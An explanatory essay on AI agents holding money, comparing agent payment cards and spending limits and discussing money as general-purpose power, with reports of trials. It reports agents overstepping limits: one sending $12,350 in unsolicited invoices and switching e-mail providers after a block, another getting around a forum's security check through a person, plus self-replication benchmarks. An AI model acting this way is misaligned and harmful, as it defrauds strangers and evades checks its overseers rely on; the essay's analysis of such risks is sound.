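# Money as a general-purpose means for AI agents, and spending controls as limits on it

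## What it means for an AI agent to have money

An AI agent is a language-model system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little or no approval of individual steps. A language model alone only produces text, but one connected to a web browser, an e-mail account or a payment card can click a button, send a message or place an order. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and whose money it spends. *Agent cards*, a help page from Mercury, a US company that provides accounts to businesses, lists the purchases Mercury expects agents to make: supplier payments, flights, online advertising, software subscriptions and metered access to other companies' programs.

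Principals and financial companies limit how AI agents spend money. Many of these limits, such as a monthly maximum or a list of permitted sellers, are taken from company credit cards. Their effect is much less clear when the spender is software that works at any hour and can buy almost anything sold online.

An AI agent "has money" only in the sense that it has permission to spend somebody else's. Software is not a legal person, so an agent cannot own a bank balance or owe a debt. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that finance departments at large firms can keep the cash in one place and give software only the authority to create approved obligations. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a technical paper on identity for agents, distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives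 the agent a right to act that expires after a set time.

Paying by card is one of an agent's affordances, which here means the actions that its tools and permissions make possible. The word has no settled meaning in the field. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish affordances (the resources and opportunities available to a system) from permissions (the authorisations to use them). *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) applies "affordance" to the components and design of a system and calls the actions themselves capabilities.

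Anthropic's *Privacy.com*, an entry in the company's directory of add-ons for its Claude models, describes a connection to a virtual-card service. Its tools include ones to create a card, retrieve a card's number, unpause a card and change a card's spending limit. An agent with access to the spending-limit tool could raise its own limit, unless a person has to approve the change or the service imposes a separate ceiling.

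An agent's reach is everything it can bring about through the actions available to it, including purchases. For example, giving a payment card to an agent that can already read an airline's prices in a browser lets it buy someone a seat on a flight.

### Five ways to give an agent money

The simplest arrangement is to let the agent use a person's existing card. In the crudest version, someone types the card number into the agent's configuration file. The Paypers' *Oobit launches programmable corporate cards for AI agents* describes this practice as typical, though the article is about a company that sells an alternative. A debit card draws on the cardholder's own bank balance, while a credit card draws on money lent by the issuer, the bank that provides the card. The cardholder can freeze either kind, and the issuer can refuse a payment. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer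 Credit Cards* (2026) reports that one large bank has done so.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, is a more careful version of the stored card. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the chosen card before each purchase and approves it with a fingerprint or face scan, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. The agent therefore has no discretion at the moment of payment. The card network also issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so that neither the agent nor the seller sees the real number.

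A virtual card is a card number that software issues for one agent, merchant or purchase, with its own limits. The card itself holds no money. Ramp, which sells such cards, lists a bank account, a credit line and a prepaid balance as the possible sources of funds, and whoever owns the account or balance, or owes on the credit line, pays for the purchase. Mercury compares its customer to a company whose employee uses a corporate card. A virtual card is more practical than a borrowed personal card because the principal can freeze that one number and leave the others working. The issuer can still decline any payment.

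With a prepaid balance, the principal pays in a sum and the agent spends it down. What the principal owns depends on who holds the money. If a card provider holds it, the principal has a claim on the provider for the unspent part, and the provider can block the account. If the principal has bought credit from a single seller, such as a cloud-computing company, the seller already has the money and the principal has a claim to services, with a refund only where the terms allow one. The balance limits the agent's spending only while automatic top-ups are off.

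A bank login gives the agent access to the principal's online banking. The money still belongs to the principal, and the bank can refuse a transfer or lock the account, but the agent may be able to do anything the principal can do there, such as paying new recipients, moving savings and perhaps applying for credit. The principal may also have little time to react, because instant transfers are hard to recall. Payment companies are working on narrower access, in which the customer authorises a payment from a linked account without sharing a password. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Gives Bank Accounts a Bigger Role in AI Shopping* (2026) describes one such proposal, with a Thai bank, that is still exploratory.

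Crypto wallets differ from all of these because someone other than the legal owner can control the money. A wallet contains a private key, a secret number that signs transfers, and the network carries out any validly signed transfer regardless of who legally owns the coins. The legal owner is ordinarily still the principal. No bank can refuse the transfer, although the companies behind the main stablecoins (crypto tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar) can freeze tokens at a given address. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that a plain key is a poor fit for autonomous agents and recommends building limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even when the software directing the agent misbehaves.

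Two products show how an AI agent can have money. The MoonAgents Card lets a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, draw on the user's stablecoins at the moment of purchase. The user keeps custody of the wallet and can revoke the contract's approval to draw on it at any time, according to The Paypers' *MoonPay launches MoonAgents Card for stablecoin payments*. Visa's experimental wallet asks the owner before every payment by default, according to CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD*. The wallet also lets the agent earn stablecoins by taking paid tasks, so the agent may be able to spend more than the owner first put in.

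### One purchase from instruction to receipt

Suppose the owner of a small design studio wants an agent to book a flight. The studio is the principal, the airline is the seller, and the studio banks with Mercury. The owner opens Mercury's app, creates a virtual card, ticks the box that marks it as an agent card and sets a monthly limit of $500. Mercury allows only people to do this step. The owner tells the agent to find a morning flight for less than $400.

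The agent searches, picks a flight and fills in the passenger's details. At the checkout, it requests the card number, expiry date and security code from Mercury's system and enters them in the airline's form. The card details are then also on whatever systems run the agent, which may include the servers of the company that supplies the model. Mercury tells customers that it no longer controls how the details are protected after that point.

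The airline's payment processor sends a request over the Mastercard network to the card's issuer, which for Mercury's debit cards is Column N.A., a US bank. The request identifies the card, the seller and the amount. If the card is active, the account has the funds and the amount is within the limit, the issuer approves the payment, which is called authorisation. The airline issues the ticket and emails a receipt, and Mercury's records show the amount, the merchant and the date. Later the airline claims the final amount, which is called clearing, and the money moves.

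The words "morning" and "less than $400" don't appear in that request. The owner gave those instructions to the agent, and the issuer can't check them. If the agent had chosen an afternoon flight at $480, the payment would have gone through because it was below the $500 limit. The studio would owe the money and would have to contact the airline or use Mercury's ordinary dispute process. With ChatGPT Wallet, the owner would have seen the flight and the price before approving the purchase, but would have had to be there to do so. OpenAI expects to relax this requirement eventually by letting users delegate purchases within set spending limits, product categories or periods of time, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases* (2026).

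### Agent cards in late 2026

When Mercury launched its Agent Cards in August 2026, its chief executive, Immad Akhund, said that people had already been issuing the company's ordinary virtual cards to agents by hand, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026). Sunrate, a business-payments company, has since launched its own card, and Wirex, a payments and crypto company, has launched an agent called Navoka. The Paypers covered the Sunrate card and Navoka in separate reports, which relay what the companies say about their controls and cite no independent test of them.

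| | Mercury Agent Cards | Sunrate Agentic Card | Wirex Navoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent uses | A virtual debit or credit card | Virtual cards in several currencies | A bank account number (IBAN), a debit card and stablecoin wallets |
| Who sets the limits | A person, in the app | The company, through its policies | The user |
| Stated limits | A daily, weekly or monthly sum | Merchant category, amount, currency, geography, validity period | Permitted merchants, spending limits, daily caps, countries |
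| Payment outside the limits | Automatic refusal | A flag, a block or review by a person | A wait for the user's approval |

The companies disagree about whether an agent should be able to create cards. Mercury treats this as a danger and asks customers to imagine an agent that creates many cards and spends on all of them at once. Sunrate sells it as a feature, letting authorised agents create and manage payment instruments themselves within the company's rules. Twenty cards with a $500 limit each allow $10,000 of spending, so a business that lets an agent create cards also needs a limit on the total across all of them.

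It is also uncertain how far Mercury's controls go beyond limiting the amount an agent can spend. PYMNTS reported that the company using the card controls the eligible merchants and spending categories. CFOtech US also describes restrictions by merchant name or merchant category code (a four-digit code that classifies the seller, not the item sold), but as part of the wider budgeting system that Mercury launched alongside the cards. On its own help page, Mercury mentions only limits on the amount for agent cards and promises more granular controls in the future. On this evidence, customers can count only on the spending cap.

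Navoka comes closest to an agent with money of "its own", since it pays from accounts separate from the user's personal ones. But The Paypers calls the human who sets the limits the account holder. The user can freeze the card, pause the rules and disconnect the agent's linked assistants with one switch. The permission is still broad despite the separate accounts, because the service can also buy and sell crypto assets and make recurring purchases of stocks from a list the user chooses, up to a monthly cap.

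Customers choose how tight these limits are. In *Issuing for agents*, the documentation for its rival card service, Stripe tells businesses that they can loosen the controls when they approve more budget, or remove them for trusted agents with broad mandates. Most people are more cautious for now. Only 6% of shoppers would let an agent make a purchase on its own, according to survey data that PYMNTS published in December 2026. PYMNTS also reported that fewer than one in three chief financial officers would allow AI to reallocate budgets. Access is limited too, since Navoka is open by invitation and ChatGPT Wallet began with adults in the United States on one of OpenAI's paid plans.

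### Capability and power

Giving an agent a card increases its power, meaning what it can change in the world, without changing its capability, meaning what it can do given the means. The agent in the studio example was just as good at comparing flights before it had the card, but its work could end only in a recommendation.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025) on this distinction. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and argue that power, not intelligence, is what matters for the effects of AI. As evidence, they note that people today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*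 (2026). He writes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Few people would accept that conclusion, and the obvious response is that Stalin had a state at his command.

Many AI researchers worry that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, until humans lose control of them. People who expect superintelligent systems tend to doubt that anyone can prevent capable systems from gaining power, and they concentrate on making powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent systems from gaining that power, using established techniques such as giving each system access only to what its task requires. A spending control is an attempt of this kind, because it limits the money an agent can use without changing the model.

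How well a spending limit restricts an agent's power depends on how well a sum of money measures that power. Mercury tells customers that its rules cap their "maximum exposure", meaning their own losses, at the spending limits on the agent cards they have created. The same $500 could pay for a flight, rented computing power, an advertising campaign or a stranger's labour. On Mercury's account, the customer stands to lose $500 in every case, but the effects on other people could be very different. Does a limit on an agent's money limit the money lost, the kinds of action the agent can take, or the harm done?

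## The argument that money gives an agent general reach

A flight-booking tool lets an AI agent book flights. A payment card lets it book flights and do a great many other things, most of which the person who issued the card never considered. The argument that money gives an agent general reach explains the difference between these two permissions. It runs as follows:

1. Strangers accept money for most of the goods and services that people trade.
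2. Sellers seldom ask what a buyer wants something for.
3. The agent can find things for sale, pay for them and use them.
4. A payment tool therefore adds to the agent's reach whatever the market sells at a price the agent can afford.

The premises about strangers and sellers describe the economy, and only the premise about finding, paying and using depends on the agent. This premise is easiest to satisfy for things delivered as a password or a file, such as web hosting or a database, because the agent can use them with the tools it already has. An agent that buys something physical, such as a sack of cement, needs someone to carry it, but it can pay someone to do that.

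The conclusion is about what an agent could do, regardless of what it wants. An obedient agent and a disobedient one with the same card and skills have the same reach. That reach is general but not unlimited, since the words "most" and "seldom" allow for exceptions, such as goods that sellers supply only to a buyer with a verified legal identity.

### What a budget permits

Economists have a standard way to describe what a buyer can afford. Number the goods open to the agent, meaning the ones that somebody will sell to it, from 1 to n. A bundle x is a list of quantities (x₁, …, xₙ), p is the list of prices (p₁, …, pₙ), and p·x is the total cost, p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ. With a budget B, the agent can choose any bundle for which

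p·x ≤ B.

Economists call the collection of these bundles the budget set. If a flight costs $400, an hour of a freelancer's time $25 and an hour of rented computing $2, an agent with the design studio's $500 limit could buy the flight and four hours of the freelancer's time. It could instead buy 250 hours of computing, or ten hours of the freelancer's time and 125 hours of computing.

The number of ways an agent can spend money grows quickly with its budget and the range of goods it can buy. If ten goods cost $50 each and come only in whole units, there are 184,756 ways to spend $500 or less, including buying nothing. With $1,000 there are about 30 million. If the agent could buy only one of the ten goods, $500 would give it just 11 choices. Many of the 184,756 bundles differ in trivial ways, so the count does not measure power, but there are too many for a principal who hands over a card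 to review in advance.

A spending cap guarantees that p·x stays at or below B. Whether it also limits harm depends on how the cost of a bundle relates to what the agent can do with it. Write H(x) for the worst harm, in dollars, that the agent could do to other people with bundle x. To infer a limit on harm from a limit on spending, the principal would need to know some number k such that

H(x) ≤ k(p·x)

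for every bundle, so that no purchase could do more than k dollars of damage for each dollar it cost. Total harm could then never exceed kB. But nobody can read such a number off the prices. A price reflects the seller's costs, the competition and what other customers will pay, and it mostly leaves out the effects on people who take no part in the sale, which economists call externalities. An e-mail service that costs $30 a month can carry a school's newsletter or a forged invoice to ten thousand companies, and the provider may charge the same for both.

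Two purchases can also make more harm possible together than the sum of what each would allow alone, even though their total cost is only the sum of their prices. For example, a list of elderly people's telephone numbers and a program that imitates voices are far more useful to a fraudster together than apart.

The cap does rule out every bundle that costs more than B. An agent with $500 cannot rent thousands of advanced chips for a month, so it cannot do any harm that requires them. The cap works here only because the chips are expensive, and it also rules out their harmless uses.

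### Simmel's tool and Cohen's ticket

The idea that money is a means to almost anything is much older than AI. The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), begins with the chains of steps people take to get what they want. To bring about D, a person may have to cause C, which requires B, which requires A. A tool is an object made to serve as a link in such a chain. It can be used again for other jobs, and the more jobs it can do, the less specific it is to any one of them.

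Money is the extreme case, "the purest form of the tool" in Simmel's phrase. Barter fails when one person wants what another has but owns nothing the other wants. Money solves this problem because the seller can exchange it for something else, which is possible only because money isn't tied to any particular purpose. Simmel concludes that a sum of money is worth more than whatever it eventually buys, because its owner can also choose what to buy and when. He adds that an owner can nearly always move money from one trade to another, whereas a worker can rarely move a skill. An AI agent differs from such a worker because the same model can write software, draft contracts and plan a journey, so giving it money adds an all-purpose means to skills that are already fairly general.

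Simmel also observes that people often think of a purpose because they already have the means to achieve it. An AI agent may plan in a similar way, since once it can make payments, it can consider buying a solution. *Money as Medium and Tool* (Coeckelbergh, 2016) uses Simmel's account to examine electronic currencies and high-frequency trading algorithms.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a more exact account of what money does. In *Freedom and Money*, he argues that poor people have less freedom than rich people, whereas Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls held that they have the same freedom and merely lack the means to use it. Cohen accepts, for the sake of argument, their view that freedom is the absence of interference by others. He gives the example of a woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is able to walk to the train and sit down in it, but without a ticket, the railway's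 staff will put her off. Property consists of rights to interfere with other people's use of things, and people use money to persuade owners not to exercise those rights.

The fare therefore increases the woman's power but not her capability. Cohen's point applies to an agent even if software cannot be free, because it requires only that sellers accept payment to grant requests they would otherwise refuse.

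Cohen then imagines a society without money in which the state gives each person a ticket listing alternative sets of actions he or she may perform, such as A, B and C together, or B, D and E together. He argues that a sum of money is in effect a very general ticket of this kind. The ticket has the same structure as a budget set, in which each bundle is a set of things the buyer can have together and the buyer chooses among the bundles. Unlike the ticket, a banknote does not have the alternatives printed on it. Cohen remarks that only a mind more powerful than ours could look at a five-pound note and state everything it permits. A principal who sets a $500 limit has the same difficulty stating everything that limit permits.

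Money is still weaker than a state ticket, because the seller has to be willing to sell, and the buyer must know about the product and be legally able to make a contract. Money is also not always necessary, since an owner may give something away. Cohen thinks these gaps are negligible in practice because owners seldom turn away a customer who can pay. But he is writing about people, whereas an AI agent cannot make a contract in its own name, and a seller or bank may refuse it simply because it is software. In a footnote, Cohen credits the philosopher Hillel Steiner with the point that money would become less of a general medium of exchange if sellers too often refused selected customers. If enough sellers refused AI agents, an agent could buy fewer things than a person could with the same money.

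### Why almost any goal calls for resources

Writers on AI safety reached a related conclusion by reasoning about agents' goals. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources whatever they were designed to do, because computation and physical action both consume resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), arguing that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, including the acquisition of resources. He called this instrumental convergence. For example, more computing power could help both a system designed to prove theorems and one designed to sell shoes.

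Money fits this description well because its owner can turn it into most other resources. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts it as a form of power because it "can be used in pursuit of a range of goals", and puts computing and energy technologies in the same class. He largely assumes that AI systems will seek and gain substantial power, and acknowledges that many people doubt this.

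The argument about reach concerns what money would let an agent do, so someone can accept all its premises about strangers, sellers and purchases while rejecting Omohundro and Bostrom's explanation of why an agent might want money. If they are right, a principal has another reason for caution, because an agent given some money may look for ways to get more.

### Power as a matter of permission

Narayanan and Kapoor, who want to keep capable AI systems from gaining power, start instead from the limits on that power. They set out their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and restated it that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they wrote that many of the limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". Before a new capability affects society, companies have to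 build products, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. People can intervene at each step, and a system can't remove these limits by improving its own design.

For payments, this means that an agent has purchasing power only as long as other people honour its money. A bank has to approve the payment and a merchant has to accept the order, and either can refuse. This fits with Simmel, who locates the usefulness of a coin in the social organisations and norms behind it, and with Cohen, who calls money a social power, unlike muscles, which are a physical one. The premises about strangers and sellers therefore describe habits that people could change. For now, though, a shop that accepts cards online has already agreed to deal with nearly anyone whose payment goes through, so an agent has permission to buy by default until somebody withdraws it.

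Narayanan and Kapoor also explain what external limits might look like. They doubt that a person can usefully approve every action, because the reviewer either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a competitor with a less safe system. They prefer measures that lie between full trust and constant approval:

- audits before and during use
- monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens
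- circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when it crosses a set threshold.

They also recommend least privilege, meaning only the access a task requires. This principle is awkward to apply to money. The studio's agent needed permission to buy one ticket from one airline. A card with a $500 limit gave it roughly the right amount of money but also let it spend that money on many other things.

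The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected in its 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious institutions, even though the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI systems that predict sepsis, for example, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions having chosen to adopt it. The group also doubts that external limits are independent of what a system can do. It expects AI companies with a superintelligent system to use it to overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the reply mostly did not address their arguments, and repeated that better technical design cannot remove the external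 obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems.

For purchases, the answer probably depends on the good. Thousands of companies sell web hosting, and an agent needs only one of them to accept its order, so whether it can buy hosting depends on the most permissive seller. This extends the AI Futures Project's point about aggressive users to sellers. Where a good has a single supplier, or a law binds all its suppliers, access depends on the institutions Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The evidence about doctors supports either view only indirectly, because a doctor who types a question into ChatGPT isn't accepting a payment that someone may later dispute.

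Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker, unlike a business, can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They propose strengthening defences throughout society instead of relying on a single chokepoint. For biological attacks, they suggest better screening of synthetic-biology orders and tracking access to dangerous materials. Such checks cover what a customer is ordering, which a spending cap does not, and they work even when the principal is the attacker and would never limit the agent.

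### Four objections

Most agents have small budgets, which keep them from buying expensive things, such as large amounts of computing power, but have much less effect on the variety of things they can buy. Simmel writes that a poor person's money has hardly any of the freedom he describes, because it must go to food and shelter, and that the range of choice widens only as income grows. The comparison works badly for software. An agent doesn't eat or pay rent, and if the principal pays for the model separately, the agent can spend its whole budget on the task. Many digital goods are also cheap, and the agent supplies the labour itself. With $20 of hosting, it can build and run a website for which a person would have had to hire a programmer.

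Sellers can also refuse to deal with an agent. In the formal statement, a good becomes unavailable to the agent, whatever its budget, if every seller refuses, but refusals by only some sellers may have little effect. Simmel makes the same observation about boycotts and cartels, which defeat the owner of money only when the buyer cannot substitute something else. Suppose that twenty companies sell a service and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing an AI agent. The chance that all twenty refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the agent has about an 88% chance of finding a willing seller. The refusals may not be independent, however. If all twenty companies use the same payment processor and it blocks agents, that one decision closes the whole market to them. Refusal by sellers is therefore a stronger objection where sellers share a bank, a card network or a legal duty than where each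 decides for itself.

Agents may also spend badly, by overpaying, buying the wrong thing or falling for a fraudulent shop. This counts against the premise that the agent can find and use what it buys, and an agent too clumsy to complete a purchase gains nothing from a card. An agent that can complete purchases still gains some reach, though less than a skilled human buyer would get from the same budget. Incompetence is also a weak safeguard, because a careless buyer can harm other people by mistake and because the incompetence may not last. If the principal switches to a better model and leaves the $500 limit unchanged, the agent can do more with the same money.

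An agent can also affect the world without money. It can use free e-mail accounts, free trials and freely available software, or it can gain access to systems without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. These cases are consistent with the argument, which holds only that money adds to an agent's reach. However, taking away an agent's payment card returns it to the reach it had before, which may already be considerable, and no spending cap applies to an action that costs nothing. Buying still differs from breaking in, because a seller who has taken payment will usually help the buyer get started, while the owner of a computer system will try to shut an intruder out.

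## Buying compute, services and advertising

Computing power (compute), online services and advertising are among the easiest things for an AI agent to buy, because sellers deliver all three over the internet. Compute lets an agent do more work or run more copies of itself. Services supply it with data, hosting and accounts, and advertising gets people to look at what the agent has made.

### Compute

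An agent can rent a machine or pay an AI company to use a model. To rent a machine, it opens an account with a cloud company, enters card details and chooses a size and location. The company starts the machine within minutes and returns a network address and a login key. The agent logs in, installs software and starts a program, which keeps running while the agent does something else.

If the machine has a powerful enough chip, that program can be another AI model, because several companies publish models that anyone can download. An agent that runs on a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, cannot copy the model this way, since the files stay on the developer's servers, but it can pay for more sessions of the same model. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word.

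The smallest virtual servers can run a website and cost roughly $5 a month, and a single advanced AI chip rents for a few dollars an hour. The best figures on the cost of running an agent come from a trial in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). The company gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours, and told it to make as much money as it could. The models used about $2,800 worth of tokens in total, which is $400 per agent, or about $5.60 an hour, even though almost all of them were paused most of the time.

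Bottleneck Labs paid for the tokens separately. At the average rate, an agent that had to pay for its own model would have used up its $300 in 54 hours without buying anything else. The $300 limit therefore left out the largest cost of the trial, and a principal who wants to cap total losses has to include the cost of running the model.

A cloud company can refuse an agent at sign-up if it cannot verify the card or phone number. It can also refuse requests for expensive chips, because new customers often start with a low quota. After that it can suspend the account, but many cloud companies bill after use, so the agent may already owe money by then.

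### Services

To buy a service, an agent usually picks a plan, pays and receives an API key, a password that lets one program use another. It can use the service as soon as it copies the key into its own program. Entry-level plans for bulk email typically cost $10 to $30 a month, and many sellers offer a small free allowance.

In the seven-model trial, one agent ran on Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It built a website that checked the quality of published software, and it e-mailed the programmers to offer paid reports. When it reached its e-mail provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription to another provider, Mailjet, which accepted the payment without difficulty. The agent sent 113 more messages before Mailjet temporarily blocked the account because of this activity.

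The agent then switched to the payments company Stripe, which e-mails an invoice to anyone a business bills, and sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350 to people who had ordered nothing. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599. An agent running on xAI's Grok 4.5 sent another $81 in unsolicited invoices for the same reason. Bottleneck Labs stopped the runs and voided the invoices after it learned of the complaints.

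The Qwen agent asked strangers for about 41 times as much money as it had. Its $300 limit applied to money leaving its account but not to money it demanded from others. The e-mail limits slowed it down only until it found a company that had not yet imposed one.

### Advertising

To advertise, an agent opens an account with a platform, writes the advertisement, chooses an audience and sets a daily budget. The platform reviews the advertisement and enters it in an automatic auction each time someone in the chosen audience opens a page. The advertiser pays for each view or click. A thousand views on a large social network cost very roughly $10 in the United States, so $50 might buy 5,000 views. The price varies widely by audience and season.

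Paying for advertising views is much less certain to achieve anything than paying for a server. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial obtained 76 paid views in total. Across all methods, they attracted 11 genuine visitors, none of whom became a user.

Platforms can refuse an advertiser when it opens an account, submits an advertisement or pays, and they can close the account later. An agent with money to spend still needs a working account to advertise, as an earlier trial in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* shows. The company gave an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, $350 and 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app. Authentication errors kept the agent from setting up advertisements with Apple and Meta, and limits on its control of the browser kept it from posting on Reddit. It instead ordered 50 testers for $99.50 from a service that recruits people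 to test apps, with an incentive for them to pay for the app. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

Some agents do manage to place advertisements. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent running a café in Stockholm placed its own job advertisements on LinkedIn. The iPhone agent had money left and was willing to spend it, so something other than its budget kept it off the advertising platforms. When it could not advertise there, it bought something worse, which slightly improved its principal's user count but brought no real customers.

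### Completing a purchase

Spending money, spending it well and earning more are separate abilities. An agent that can pay may choose badly, or it may choose sensibly and still lose money because nobody wants what it sells.

Even paying can be hard. The iPhone agent created a virtual card through its bank, but a fault in the bank's system kept it from retrieving the security code. It tried a second card, but its session had expired, and it logged back in with the wrong e-mail address and found an empty wallet. It then attempted a bank transfer without the necessary login. Finally it e-mailed the testing company to ask how to pay by transfer. Its balance ended the day $99.50 lower, so the payment evidently went through. These obstacles were mostly faults rather than controls, and a principal should not expect them to last.

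The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured a more demanding version of the same ability. Its RepliBench benchmark, published in April 2025, tests the skills a model would need to spread copies of itself across the internet. These are obtaining resources, copying the model's files out of the developer's control, installing copies on new machines and keeping the copies running. The benchmark contains 86 tasks in 20 families.

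Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models in that study, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it met that standard in nine families. The models could rent machines from cloud companies but struggled with know-your-customer checks, the identity verification that banks and some other sellers must carry out. AISI concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time. One success in ten attempts is a lenient standard for shopping, because a real seller may block a customer after the second or third failure.

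AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that success rates on its self-replication evaluations had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI added that models would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, because the tests used controlled, simplified environments.

The Bottleneck Labs trials support this caveat, although they tested agents at business, not self-replication. Real websites tried to detect bots, and providers cut off accounts that sent too much e-mail. But the agents got past several of these barriers within a day or two, sometimes by asking a person for help. When a security check kept the iPhone agent off a patients' forum, the agent persuaded the forum's founder to post on its behalf.

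The seven agents in the later trial also kept most of their money. They began with $2,100 in total and spent 17% of it, ending with $1,740.20. A lower cap, such as $100 each, might have changed little about what most of them did.

### Spending it well

Project Vend is the best-known test of an agent's judgement with money. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent's task was to generate profits, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

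Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without the agent's knowledge, acted as the wholesaler. The agent's e-mail tool could not send real e-mail. This first phase therefore tested whether the agent could decide what to buy and at what price, but not whether it could navigate an unfamiliar supplier's checkout.

The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came from metal cubes, which it began stocking after an employee jokingly asked for one made of tungsten. Claudius quoted prices without checking costs, bought many cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them, and it offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. For a time, it told people to send payment to an account that did not exist. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells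 online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

Anthropic attributed many of these mistakes to inadequate tools and to the model's training as a helpful assistant. A model that tries to please the people it deals with negotiates poorly, which is a problem for any agent with a budget because some of those people will try to get its money.

In a later test, Anthropic gave the system to reporters in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. One agent ran a vending kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. According to Futurism, the operation started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. The starting balance limited the loss but did not restrict purchases to snacks.

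Andon Labs gave Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000 for a café in Stockholm. Mona arranged electricity and internet service, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, while human baristas made and served the food. About a month after opening in mid-April 2026, the café had made $5,700 in sales and used more than $16,000 of the budget.

Some of that money went on setting up the café, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on orders of 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. A member of the company's staff blamed the repeated orders on the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Once an old order dropped out of the window, the agent had no record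 of having placed it.

Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market in San Francisco, has had similar trouble with memory. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had to be reminded of the staff policy it had written. A cap on each purchase is a weak defence against repeat orders caused by forgetting, since each order may be small and reasonable. An agent that checks its past orders before placing a new one would avoid most of the waste.

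### Earning more

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the office shop did much better. Anthropic switched the model to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. As the phase went on, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to new procedures. Before quoting a price for a new product, the agent had to research the cost and delivery time. It could always see what it had paid for its stock, and it could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools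 and instructions at the same time, nobody can tell exactly how much each contributed.

The profits also depended on people. Even in the second phase, Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that Claudius would always check with a person before buying anything, although *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise of the experiment as an agent running a business with no human input. People also delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and got the agents out of awkward deals. Many of the customers were Anthropic employees who, according to the company, had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

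One of those deals shows how approving purchases one by one could miss a promise to buy later. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then pointed out that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. The contract involved no immediate purchase, so a check on purchases alone might not have caught it, even though it could have cost the shop money months later.

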